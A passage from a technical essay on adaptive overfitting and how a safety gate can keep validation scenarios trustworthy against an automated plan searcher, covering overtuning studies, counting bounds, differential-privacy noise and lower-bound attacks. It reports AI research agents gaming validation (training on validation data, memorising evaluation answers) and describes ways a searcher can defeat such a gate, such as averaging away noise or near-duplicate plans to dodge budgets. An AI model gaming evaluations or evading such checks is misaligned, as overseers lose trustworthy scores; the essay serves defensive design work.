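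Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at 14,400 runs that each tried 500 settings. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. They were more than a third lower with repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits of the data, than with a single split. Longer searches overtuned more often, though the effect levelled off. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by a smaller amount when it did.

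Stopping the search early, once further gains look too small to distinguish from noise, helped a little. Reshuffling, which draws a new split for each candidate so that the search can't settle on whatever suits one split, had mixed results. It made overtuning slightly more likely over all runs, but it lowered the odds of overtuning by about a quarter for searches that scored each candidate on a single split with ROC AUC, a common measure of ranking quality.

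In those same searches, however, reshuffling widened the gap between the winner's validation score and its true performance by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because new splits make the candidates' errors more independent, which strengthens the winner's curse. Schneider and colleagues worry little about this gap, because tuning uses scores only to rank candidates. But a gate compares a score with a fixed limit, so the gap is the main danger for the plant's owners. Reshuffling the scenarios might help their searcher find better plans while making its best scores less reliable.

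Schneider and colleagues cite a comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets, in which larger validation sets reduced overfitting from selection, but overfitting from adaptation could persist.

Architecture search automates the design of the network itself. Two networks designed this way, NASNet and PNASNet, were tested on the rebuilt ImageNet. They lost 10.3 and 10.7 points, slightly less than the 11.3 lost by the human-designed ResNet-152, and they ranked first and third on the new images. This is weak evidence that architecture search is safe from overfitting, because both searches scored their candidates on CIFAR-10 and the networks were moved to ImageNet only afterwards.

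### AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and decides what to try next. It can rewrite a whole program, whereas a hyperparameter search only chooses among settings that people have listed.

An agent can overfit quickly if it has little data. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to find a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and after each attempt it learned its prediction error on those six. Over 34 attempts, the error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

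A search can overfit its validation data and still find a good program. GEPA is an optimiser in which a language model revises a program and keeps the versions that score well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that, on a task of classifying bank customers' questions, GEPA's final program scored 12.7 points higher on its 64 validation items than on held-out data. With 256 items the difference was 5.2 points, but the real improvement was no larger. *RoboPhD* (2026) gives a reason. With a budget of 1,500 evaluations, GEPA could try only about seven candidates using 200 validation examples, but about 13 using 100. Halving the validation set improved test results in all eight comparisons, though it raised the risk of overfitting. Someone who only wants a good program may reasonably accept that risk, but the owners of a gate have to rely on the score.

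Some apparent overfitting has turned out to result from bad measurement. Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that choosing final entries by test score instead of validation score would have raised their research agents' medal rate in Kaggle competitions by 9 to 13 percentage points. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem on 30 competitions. When the agents split the data and reported scores themselves, they ranked above about 57 percent of entrants after 24 hours and no higher after 72 hours.

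To fix this, the researchers took scoring away from the agents. They fixed the splits in advance, hid the validation answers, and kept a further tenth of the data for choosing the final entry. The agents now ranked above 71.8 percent of entrants after 24 hours and 76.0 percent after 72. Choosing the final entry using the data that had guided the search gave almost the same result as using the unused tenth. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier stagnation to lucky splits and faulty scoring code rather than memorised data. Because the new procedure changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much hiding the answers helped. The researchers also warn that true overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

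In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, from census data to language modelling. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the agents saw only a score for each model they trained. In runs of up to several hundred attempts, validation and held-out performance stayed close on all eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best did just as well.

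The researchers then tried to provoke overfitting. They gave the same kind of agent direct access to the validation examples and told it to maximise validation performance "at all costs". For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. The agents often trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result.

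Agents can behave differently under the same conditions. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on a task with recordings of Quran recitation. One kept its solutions simple in all three of its runs, although the metric didn't reward simplicity. The other memorised the answers to between 19 and 41 evaluation items per run. In a second experiment, the researchers told both agents about a separate test set, and the memorising stopped. The agent that had overfitted more then produced the main algorithm that transferred better to new data, but it still lost because of one rare kind of failure. A better main algorithm would therefore be little reassurance in a safety gate, which exists largely to catch rare failures.

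### Why overfitting is often mild

One explanation for the mild results is that people submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions, which lets a test set be reused more before models overfit to it. Similar models tend to get the same examples right or wrong, so a thousand of them have far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. If two plans for the plant each fail in 5 percent of conditions but have different outcomes in only 1 percent, the difference between their scores on 16,100 scenarios varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.24 if their failures were independent.

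An automated searcher won't necessarily keep its plans similar. Designers of evolutionary searches often encourage variety, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues use a parameter that controls how much variety to allow. In the recipe with 9,999 settings, each setting's effect is independent of the others, so similarity between plans doesn't protect against overfitting.

Successful researchers may make only a few choices that matter. To test this, Bertran and colleagues had a language model summarise each agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A new agent, given only the summary and the training data, matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A strategy that short, drawn from the field's familiar methods, has little room for details about particular validation examples. When the researchers provoked overfitting, new agents given even 128-token summaries failed to match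 any of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, though they also failed on six of the other 64.

This protection can extend to an automated searcher that picks from familiar methods and sees only scores, but it fails for a searcher that can adjust thousands of numbers separately. No 128-token summary could hold the recipe's 9,999 choices of direction. A plant's control plan sets many valve positions and temperatures, so it may be closer to this second case than to the usual machine-learning experiment.

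People also pay little attention to small gains. They forget old results, give too much weight to recent ones and tend to act only on clear improvements, which the Ladder, a leaderboard rule, formally requires. The adaptive recipe needs a searcher that records 9,999 effects averaging 0.006 each and acts on every one. Hardly any person would do that, but a program easily can, so this explanation is the least reassuring of all when the searcher is a program. Agents did equally well with less detailed feedback, which suggests that current agents seldom use such small differences, but nothing prevents them from doing so.

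Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed in 2019 that reusing a test set does less harm when each question has many possible answers, because a searcher has more to guess. Schneider and colleagues likewise saw more overtuning on tasks with two classes than on tasks with many. A run of the plant either fails or doesn't, so this protection doesn't apply to the gate.

Finally, in most of these studies real progress was easier to find than false progress. Kooklan's late corrections suggest that this changes once the real improvements run out. If no achievable plan meets the plant's limit, only lucky plans and exploits can pass, and a tireless searcher will keep submitting plans long after an engineer would have given up.

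The owners can measure how strongly their own searcher overfits. Before a trial search, they randomly split a larger collection of scenarios, as Kaggle does, into two sets of 16,100. They let the searcher query only one set, then score its best plans on the other. If those plans do up to about 0.7 points worse, the luck of selection is enough to explain the drop. If they do several points worse, the searcher has probably adapted to the scenarios, and the gate needs formal protection. A mild result is harder to rely on, because it applies only to that searcher, with those instructions and that access. The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested went from no visible overfitting to severe overfitting with the same underlying language model.

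## Counting how much the answers reveal

Testing one searcher reveals little about the next, so a guarantee that covers every searcher has to depend on something the owners control. The simplest option is the length of the answers. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts can form only 1,024 different transcripts, so they can lead a given searcher to at most 1,024 different final plans, however clever it is.

### The description-length bound

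Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose that the engineers draw the scenarios at random, and that for any plan fixed before the draw, the gate wrongly passes it with probability at most p. If the transcript has at most b bits, then

Pr[ the gate wrongly passes the searcher's final plan ] ≤ 2ᵇ · p

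The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that the searcher makes no random choices. Each possible transcript y then leads it to one particular final plan, and there are at most 2ᵇ transcripts. Someone who knew the searcher's program could list all these plans before the draw.
2. Let R(y) be the set of draws for which the gate would wrongly pass the plan that follows from y. That plan is fixed, so the probability that the draw S lands in R(y) is at most p.
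3. The real draw produces some transcript, and the gate wrongly passes the final plan only if S lies in R(y) for that transcript. S must then lie in at least one of the 2ᵇ sets, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most 2ᵇ · p.

If the searcher makes random choices, the argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average. The argument is the same union bound used for a fixed list of plans, and it also works for an adaptive searcher because short answers limit how many plans the list must include.

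The proof works without noise, so the gate can report exact verdicts. It also doesn't assume that the scenarios are independent, because the way the engineers draw them matters only through p. If all the records come from a handful of winters, the theorem still holds, but the engineers can't use Hoeffding's inequality to bound p and must find another way.

S can also be a whole verifying model that the engineers draw at random, including the seed of a neural network. Hiding a seed with differential privacy took about 1,500 networks for a single answer. Counting works with one network because it only requires that there be few possible answers, however strongly each one depends on the seed. Suppose that, for any given plan, one seed in a million produces a network that wrongly passes it. After ten verdicts, the chance that the network wrongly passes the final plan is at most 1,024 in a million,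 or about 0.1 percent. After 20 verdicts, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

The factor 2ᵇ can't be improved in general. Suppose a programming error in the model has removed sticking from one of the plant's 1,024 valves, chosen at random, and an exploit must rely on that valve. For a plan fixed in advance, p is 1/1,024. If the gate answered any yes-no question about the model, ten questions that each halved the list of valves would find the right one with certainty. A gate that only judges plans reveals less, so a searcher that tries one valve per plan has about a 10 percent chance of success after 100 proposals.

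This argument depends on p being small for *every* plan the searcher could name before making any queries. The hot-running plan doesn't meet that condition. If the simulator leaves out sticking valves altogether, the gate will pass the plan on almost any draw of scenarios, so p is close to 1 and the bound is useless even at b = 0. A searcher that already has information about the flaw, perhaps from an accident report, can find such a plan without making any queries.

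### How many scenarios each answer costs

Suppose that the plant's limit is a 3 percent failure rate and that the gate passes only plans that score 1 percent or less, which allows for the two-point tolerance. A plan that exceeds the limit can pass only if its score is more than two points too low. For one fixed plan and independent scenarios, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives p ≤ exp(−2τ²n). Setting 2ᵇ · p equal to β and solving for n gives

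n ≥ (b·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2τ²)

With τ = 0.02 and β = 0.05, this is about 3,700 scenarios plus 866 for each bit. For 10,000 unrestricted verdicts, the total is (6,931.5 + 3.0)/0.0008, or about 8.7 million. That is much less than the 161 million needed to use fresh scenarios each time, but over 500 times the 16,100 needed for a fixed list. With unrestricted verdicts, 16,100 scenarios would be enough for only 14.

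Most of the transcripts in that count contain thousands of passes, and a gate can rule them out by limiting passes. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm SparseValidate limits one of the two answers in this way for any yes-no question about the data. It has one budget for the total number of questions and a smaller one for the answer that should be rare, and it stops when either runs out. Their rare answer is a warning that a result has failed validation, but the arithmetic is the same whichever answer is limited. In the plant, the gate would limit passes.

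With at most 20 passes among 10,000 proposals, the number of possible transcripts is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(10,000, j) for j from 0 to 20. The last term dominates and is roughly 10,000²⁰/20!, whose natural logarithm is 184.21 − 42.34 = 141.87. The logarithm of the exact sum is 141.85, or about 205 bits instead of 10,000. The final plan then needs (141.85 + 3.00)/0.0008, or about 181,000 scenarios.

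Besides a safe final plan, the owners want all 10,000 scores to be within two points of the truth in either direction. The union bound must then cover up to 10,000 plans for each transcript and errors of both signs, so ln(2 × 10,000/0.05) = 12.90 replaces the 3.00. This gives 154.75/0.0008, or about 193,400, so 194,000 scenarios are enough, which is 12 times the number for a fixed list. If each pass also came with one of 50 possible scores, the number of transcripts would grow by a factor of up to 50²⁰, and the owners would need about 98,000 more scenarios.

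A searcher that submits 20 slight variants of one safe plan will waste the whole budget. Dwork and colleagues leave it to the searcher to use its queries sparingly. When many plans pass, adding noise to the pass-fail test can reduce how much of the budget each pass uses.

The rule that needs the fewest scenarios is to stop testing at the first pass and carry out that plan. Until then the searcher has received only "fail" answers, so its proposals follow a single sequence that someone could have written down before the scenarios were drawn. About 15,300 scenarios are then enough to cover the plan that passes, even though the searcher was free to adapt.

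The owners can also count the bits in the plan instead of the bits in the answers. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine describing an image classifier to a referee who knows everything people knew when the test set was made, but nothing they have learned since. The referee is independent of the test set, so the union bound applies to everything one could describe to the referee in the same number of bits, no matter how many models researchers tried. The referee would understand "train with momentum 0.9", but the description would have to spell out batch normalisation, a later technique that may have become popular because it did well on well-known test sets.

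By this count, describing the network ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how one encodes English and whether the referee already knows an earlier network. Its measured error on 50,000 images was 4.49 percent, and the corresponding 95 percent upper limits on its true error range from 7.39 to 9.49 percent. A control plan built from a few familiar rules might take about as few bits, while the plan with 9,999 freely chosen directions would take 9,999.

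Arora and Zhang also use an inequality that is sharper than Hoeffding's when errors are rare. For a gate that passes plans at a 1 percent failure rate to enforce a 3 percent limit, it reduces the number of scenarios needed per revealed bit from 866 to about 100. Checking the final plan after at most 20 passes would then take about 21,000 scenarios instead of 181,000. This reduction disappears if the owners want accurate scores for every plan, including those that fail half the time.

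### Rate limits and rounding

Many gates already restrict answers without any such calculation. Blum and Hardt (2015) report in *The Ladder* that Kaggle protected its public leaderboards mainly by limiting how often teams could submit and partly by rounding scores. They call such measures "poorly understood heuristics".

Counting bits shows roughly how much limiting queries and rounding answers each help. Cutting the number of unrestricted verdicts from 10,000 to 100 reduces the scenarios needed for a safe final plan from 8.7 million to about 90,000. Rounding helps less, since an exact failure rate on 16,100 scenarios carries up to 14 bits and one rounded to the nearest two percentage points still carries nearly six. Some rounding is essential, though, if the searcher can ask for the average of any quantity it likes, because with unlimited digits a single answer could encode the entire dataset,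 as Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*.

Even coarse rounding doesn't stop the recipe with 9,999 settings. The recipe uses only the direction of each average effect, so a one-bit answer that indicates whether the average is above zero works as well as the exact figure.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that no rule without noise can protect the scenarios for many more than n questions if the searcher has unlimited computing power. Their searcher keeps a list of every scenario set consistent with the answers so far. Because the gate adds no noise, the searcher can work out how it would respond for each set on the list. It then asks a yes-no question to which any accurate answer eliminates a fixed share of those sets. After about n log n questions, the searcher knows the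 scenarios and can submit a plan that does well only on them.

The counting bound guarantees safety for a number of verdicts proportional to n, so a gate without noise can do little better against such a searcher. If the gate has r private random bits, the attack still needs only about n log n + r questions. But real searchers have limited computing power. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a gate without outside randomness can do about as well against them as a noisy one by extracting random-looking bits from its own scenarios.

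Unlike rounding, a rate limit also gives some protection against systematic error. Suppose the searcher proposes plans blindly and one proposal in 10,000 exploits a fault in the simulator. (This is a proportion of proposals for one fixed model, whereas p is a probability over random draws of the model for one fixed plan.) The chance of at least one exploit in 10,000 proposals is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. For 100 proposals it is about 1 percent.

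The same limit makes it harder to find a good plan. If one proposal in 1,000 is safe and passes, 10,000 proposals will almost certainly include one, but 100 proposals have less than a 10 percent chance of including one. Under either limit, one passing plan in 11 is an exploit, so a rate limit leaves the owners with fewer passing plans but no more reason to trust any one of them. Few searchers guess blindly, and if some knowledge of valves raises the share of exploits to one proposal in 100, 100 proposals give a searcher a 63 percent chance of finding one.

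### Combining bit limits with privacy limits

A short answer can depend entirely on one scenario, which differential privacy forbids. A private answer can have many digits, which a bit limit forbids. To use both kinds of answer in one gate, the owners need a common unit, and Dwork and colleagues introduced *max-information* for this purpose. The max-information between the draw S and the transcript Y is the smallest number m such that, for every possible draw s and transcript y,

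Pr[ S = s | Y = y ] ≤ 2ᵐ · Pr[ S = s ]

In other words, reading the transcript never makes any set of scenarios more than 2ᵐ times as likely as it was before. An approximate version allows exceptions with small probability γ. The chance that the gate wrongly passes the final plan is then at most 2ᵐ · p + γ.

A transcript of b bits has approximate max-information of at most b + log₂(1/γ). For answers that are together ε-differentially private, with no δ, and that come from n independent scenarios, the limit is

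log₂(e) · ( ε²n/2 + ε·√(n·ln(2/γ)/2) )

The amounts add up over successive stages, even when the searcher uses one stage to choose its questions in the next.

Suppose the owners want to give the searcher ten noisy scores before the stage with at most 20 passes. They set ε = 0.001 for each score, or 0.01 in total, and γ = 0.01. The ten scores then count as about 25 bits revealed, and the number of scenarios needed for a safe final plan rises from 181,000 to about 203,000. With that many scenarios, the Laplace noise stays within 1.5 points in 95 percent of answers. Ten exact scores rounded to the nearest two points would count as about 57 bits and require about 49,000 extra scenarios, compared with about 22,000 for the noisy scores.

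The noisy scores have to come before the verdicts because the formula assumes independent scenarios. Once the searcher has seen some verdicts, the scenario sets that remain possible no longer look like independent draws. Dwork and colleagues have another bound that works in any order, but it would allow the same ten scores to reveal up to about 2,900 bits.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, extended the approach to (ε, δ)-privacy, which covers Gaussian noise and the sharper composition theorem. Their result also requires independent data. They showed that the order of the answers can matter by constructing a case in which a short answer followed by an (ε, δ)-private one reveals the whole dataset, although either kind is safe alone.

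*Maximal leakage*, a later measure, avoids some of these complications. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) applied it to this problem. The measure takes the highest probability that each possible answer can have under any draw, adds these up and takes the logarithm. It also accumulates by addition, and for exact answers it gives the 2ᵇ · p bound without the extra γ. If a gate reverses each verdict at random a quarter of the time, the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so a verdict leaks about 0.58 bits. The owners would need about 507 scenarios per verdict instead of 866, but the searcher's answers would be wrong one time in four.

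## Adding noise to numerical scores

While every plan fails, a searcher learns little from pass-or-fail verdicts. A score also shows which of two failing plans came closer, and most optimisers depend on that. A gate can give out scores for thousands of adaptive queries if it adds Gaussian noise to each one. Privacy researchers call this procedure the Gaussian mechanism:

1. Before the first query, the owners choose the number of scenarios n, the standard deviation σ of the noise, and a total budget.
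2. When the searcher submits a plan q, the gate runs it in all n scenarios and computes the failure rate q(S).
3. The gate draws a new random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, adds it to q(S), and returns only the sum.
4. It adds 1/(2n²σ²) to a running total, and it closes when another answer would take the total over the budget.

The charge in step 4 belongs to a variant of the definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which the losses from Gaussian noise simply add up. After k answers the total is ρ = k/(2n²σ²). Jung and colleagues give the conversion into the usual terms. For any δ between 0 and 1, the whole transcript is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

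ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(√(πρ)/δ))

Every answer costs the same, whatever the plan, so the owners know from the start how many queries the budget covers.

### From the sample to the distribution

The added noise makes every answer slightly wrong, but the owners can still rely on the answers because of the theorem by Jung and colleagues on accurate, private answers. It is called a *transfer theorem* because it extends accuracy on S to P, and its proof is a thought experiment.

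1. Let the searcher finish, and keep the transcript. Then imagine discarding S and drawing a replacement S′ from all the scenario sets that could have produced this transcript, each with its probability given the transcript. The pair (S′, transcript) has exactly the same probability distribution as the pair (S, transcript).
2. The noise is small, so every answer a lies within α of q(S), except with some small probability β₀. By the first step, the same is true of q(S′). But S′ arrived after the gate had committed to its answers. An answer can be close to q(S′) for nearly every possible S′ only if it is close to the average of q(S′) over all of them. Markov's inequality puts it within α + c of that average, except with probability β₀/c.
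3. Because the answers are private, replacing one scenario barely changes the probability of any transcript. By Bayes' rule, reading the transcript then barely changes the probability that the set contains any given scenario. The average of q(S′) must therefore lie within (e^ε − 1) + 2d of q(P), except with probability δ/d.
4. Adding the two gaps puts every answer within α + c + (e^ε − 1) + 2d of q(P), except with probability β₀/c + δ/d. The numbers c and d can be any positive values.

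Exact scores pass the second step because they match S with no error, but they fail the third because a long list of them may be consistent with only one set of scenarios.

*Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (Shenfeld and Ligett, 2021) gives an exact formula for the gap in the third step. The gap equals the covariance between a plan's result in a scenario and the factor by which the transcript has made that scenario more likely. Leaked information therefore does harm only if the searcher uses it to choose a plan that does unusually well or badly in the scenarios the transcript has made more likely. Differential privacy limits how much information leaks, so it protects against a searcher that makes the worst possible use of that information.

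Dwork and colleagues proved the first transfer theorem in their work on statistical validity. Earlier learning theory had already shown that stable algorithms, whose output changes little when one data point changes, don't overfit. But Dwork and colleagues point out that this kind of stability can disappear when an analyst runs several stable algorithms in sequence. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) attributes differential privacy's success here to composition and post-processing, which let designers build a gate from separate private components.

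The first theorem required a number of scenarios proportional to √k/τ^2.5, ignoring logarithms. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) reduced this to √k/τ², a reduction by a factor of about seven at τ = 0.02. It also relaxed the upper limit on δ, ignoring constants, from (β/k)^(1/τ), or about 10⁻²⁶⁵ for the plant, to τβ, or 0.001.

Their proof uses a hypothetical *monitor* that runs about 1/β copies of the whole interaction, each on its own dataset, and selects the worst answer. The monitor can use the true distribution because it exists only in the proof. It is a form of post-processing, so it is private too. A private procedure is unlikely to find a query whose score is badly wrong. But if each copy went wrong with probability much above β, the monitor would nearly always find such a query.

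This argument leads to large constants. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) optimised them numerically, but Jung and colleagues report that noise still beat fresh data only for enormous datasets. Their own proof doesn't use the monitor, and it shows that noise can beat fresh data on far smaller datasets.

### Twice the scenarios, four times the queries

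The recipe with 9,999 settings shows how noise helps. With exact averages, its error is about √(d/n) because the searcher always picks the direction that looks better on S.

Suppose the gate adds noise with a σ much larger than 1/√n, the typical size of each setting's chance effect. Most of what the searcher sees is then noise, so it picks that direction only slightly more than half the time. This shrinks its average gain from each setting by a factor of σ√n, and the combined error falls to about √d/(nσ).

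With noise of a fixed size, d can therefore grow in proportion to n² instead of n without increasing the error, so doubling the number of scenarios allows four times as many queries. The same rate holds against every searcher, because in the privacy formula ε depends on k and n almost entirely through √k/(nσ). No computationally efficient mechanism can do much better.

### The bill for 10,000 scores

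Jung and colleagues work out the theorem for Gaussian noise with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer lies within

zσ + (e^ε − 1) + 6δ/β

of q(P). Here z is the number of standard deviations that all k noise draws stay within, except with probability δ. For the plant, good choices are σ = 0.0015 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which make z about 6.1. With 24 million scenarios, ε is about 0.0095 for the whole transcript. The three terms come to 0.92, 0.96 and 0.12 percentage points, which together just fit the tolerance of two points.

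This δ is larger than 1/n, which would be unacceptable for records about people, but the owners of the plant don't mind if the searcher learns one scenario in 24 million.

The table compares adding noise with using fresh scenarios for every plan, and with rounding exact scores to the nearest 0.4 points. The figure for rounded scores comes from counting the possible transcripts, as the figure for verdicts did.

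| Method | Scenarios needed | Simulated runs for 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh scenarios for every plan | 161 million | 161 million |
| Rounded exact scores | 85 million | 850 billion |
| Gaussian noise | 24 million | 240 billion |

Adding noise takes about 15 percent as many scenarios as using the fresh sets, and the advantage grows with the number of queries. For a million plans, noise would take about 265 million scenarios and fresh sets about 22 billion. For fewer than about 330 plans, fresh sets take fewer scenarios.

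The last column matters at least as much if running the simulator takes a lot of compute. The noisy gate runs every plan in all 24 million scenarios, which takes about 1,500 times as many runs as using fresh sets. If the engineers can generate new scenarios at will, they should use a fresh set for each plan. Noise is worth the extra runs when scenarios are scarce, for example because each comes from a recorded event.

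The owners may also be able to limit how often the searcher adapts. Plans that the searcher submits together, before seeing any of their scores, count as a fixed list, so one fresh set of 16,100 scenarios is enough for each batch. The gate can enforce this by withholding scores until the batch is complete. Batching takes fewer scenarios than adding noise for up to about 1,490 batches, and the recipe with 9,999 settings needs only two batches.

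Experiments by Liu and colleagues show the same pattern. Their first analysis consisted of 400 questions asked at once and then one more based on all the answers, and splitting the data gave the smallest error. In a second analysis, where each of 400 steps depended on earlier answers, Gaussian noise reduced the error.

All these figures assume independent scenarios, and 24 million records from a few winters would not be independent. In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) allow correlated data but restrict the searcher to queries whose averages are normally as reliable as they would be with independent data. They show that, even with this restriction, a gate that adds noise from a fixed distribution cannot safely answer more than about n queries on n records in the worst case, however large the noise is. Their attack works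 on datasets in which a few distinct records each appear many times. It identifies those records one after another, using queries that each concern only a small part of the data.

### Which noise to add

Laplace noise with a scale of 0.0015 uses no more of the budget than Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015, but it produces large values more often. To cover 10,000 draws with the same δ, the owners must allow for noise of up to 20.7 times the scale instead of 6.1 standard deviations, which raises the number of scenarios to about 80 million. Laplace noise is still useful for a gate that needs δ = 0, as the max-information formula requires.

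The owners can also add noise that never exceeds a fixed limit, so that they needn't allow for rare large draws. Yuval Dagan and Gil Kur designed such a distribution. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) uses their technique to control the largest error over all answers without an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of queries.

A gate can also exploit similarities between queries. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) replaces the factor √k in the error bound with a measure of the queries' shared structure, which is never larger than √k and can be much smaller. This might help a searcher that makes small changes to one plan, but it would not help one that tries unrelated plans.

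The size of the noise can also depend on the plan. If one plan fails in 1 percent of scenarios and another in 50 percent, the first plan's score varies by chance a fifth as much as the second's, yet the standard gate adds the same noise to both. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) describes a gate that measures the variance of each plan's results on S and scales the noise to match, with a minimum so that the noise never reaches zero. With 24 million scenarios and the paper's settings, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01 points for the first plan and 0.05 points for the second.

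This helps most when the searcher compares two similar plans, because the difference between their scores has low variance and the gate can report it very precisely.

The method doesn't satisfy differential privacy with useful parameters. Feldman and Steinke instead use a weaker condition that averages over the scenarios, so the method may reveal a lot about a few scenarios if it reveals little about the rest. Their guarantee bounds the expected error, and converting it into a 95 percent guarantee with Markov's inequality makes the error bound 20 times as large. Two-point accuracy would then take about 70 million scenarios, even for plans that fail only 1 percent of the time.

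Shenfeld and Ligett get high-probability guarantees from ordinary Laplace or Gaussian noise if the owners know an upper limit on the variance of every query. If no plan failed in more than 1 percent of conditions, their formulas would require about 4.8 million scenarios with Laplace noise and 14 million with Gaussian noise. With a limit of 5 percent, the Laplace figure is back to about 24 million. The owners can seldom guarantee such a limit, because a searcher that is still learning will propose many plans that fail far more often than that.

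Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, uses random subsampling instead of adding noise to the score. For each plan, the gate picks some of the n scenarios at random, runs the plan only in those, and reports the fraction in which it fails. The resulting random error adjusts to the variance without anyone measuring it, because a random sample gives a steadier estimate for a plan that rarely fails.

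Each run gives one yes-or-no result from one randomly chosen scenario, so it reveals very little. Blanc proves that the information it adds about S is at most 4/n on average. In the plant, about 64,500 runs per plan would keep all 10,000 reported scores within one point of q(S), with 95 percent probability. With 24 million scenarios, all 645 million runs together would reveal at most about 155 bits. The gate would also do far less computing, running each plan in 64,500 scenarios instead of 24 million.

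The gate can stop early when the result is clear. A plan that fails in half of all scenarios will fail about 50 of its first 100 runs, which is enough to reject it against a limit of 3 percent. The gate can save the remaining runs for closer cases. The guarantee depends only on the total number of runs. Its main drawback is that the owners can't calculate from the theorem how many scenarios their own gate needs. Blanc proves that this number grows as √k/τ², up to logarithms, but doesn't specify the constants.

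### When the noise is wrong

Too little noise gives a false sense of security, because the answers look random but the searcher can average the noise away over many queries. Suppose the owners keep their original 16,100 scenarios and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. A single score already varies by about 0.17 points depending on which scenarios were drawn, so the noise hides less than half of the variation the searcher wants to see. The recipe that uses only failure rates still produces a plan that scores about 3.1 percent on the scenarios, when the true failure rate is 5 percent. Without noise, the score would be 2.6 percent.

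Noise of 0.44 points would raise that plan's score to about 4.0 percent, which is within two points of the truth. But the largest of 10,000 such noise draws could be about two points, leaving no room for any other error, and a better attack than this one might do more damage. The owners can check whether the noise is too weak by repeating the trial search on two sets of scenarios with the noise switched on. If the searcher's best plans still do much worse on the second set, the owners need more scenarios or fewer queries, and they can calculate how many from the formula for the total error.

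Noise larger than the safety margin causes the opposite problem. The design with 24 million scenarios needs n × σ to be 36,000. With only a million scenarios, the same budget would require noise of 3.6 points, and with 16,100 scenarios, more than 200 points. This problem is easy to notice because some failure rates come out negative, and the same plan may pass one day and fail the next.

Such a gate is also unsafe. With noise of 3.6 points, a plan that fails in 5 percent of scenarios has about a 13 percent chance of scoring 1 percent or less. A searcher that submitted 10,000 such plans would get more than 1,300 passes from the noise alone. The passing score must therefore allow for the luckiest noise draw among all the queries. If that leaves no usable margin, the owners can cut the number of queries, collect more scenarios, or return only noisy pass/fail verdicts, which use less of the budget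 when few plans pass.

Repeating a query is the simplest way to reduce the noise. If the searcher submits one plan 100 times and averages the answers, noise of 0.15 points shrinks to 0.015. The privacy guarantee still holds if the gate counts every answer against the budget, because the formula for ρ covers identical queries too. Four answers with the usual noise use exactly as much of the budget as one answer with half the noise, so the searcher gains nothing by repeating a query.

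The danger arises when a gate counts only new plans against the budget but draws new noise for every query. If the searcher repeated each of its 10,000 plans 100 times, the true total would be 100 times what the gate had recorded, and the privacy term in the error bound would rise from 0.96 points to about 12. The same can happen if several searchers have separate budgets for the same scenarios and share their answers.

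To prevent this, the gate can store each answer and return it whenever the searcher resubmits the same plan, without using any more of the budget. A searcher may try to get around this by changing a valve setting by a millionth, which makes a new plan with practically the same failures. The gate should count that plan in full against the budget. It shouldn't identify copies by checking whether two plans fail in the same scenarios, because the searcher could then learn something exact about S from a reused answer.

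## How many adaptive questions can be answered at all

With Gaussian noise, the number of queries that a gate can safely answer grows with the square of n, the number of scenarios. In 2014 computer scientists began to prove that no practical gate can answer far more than this if it has to work against every possible searcher.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that a searcher that knows the distribution P, but not which scenarios the gate holds, can make any computationally efficient gate give a wrong answer after about n³ queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduces this to about n², which matches the number a gate can answer by adding noise. In both proofs the searcher uses the answers to work out which scenarios the gate holds.

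### Finding the gate's scenarios

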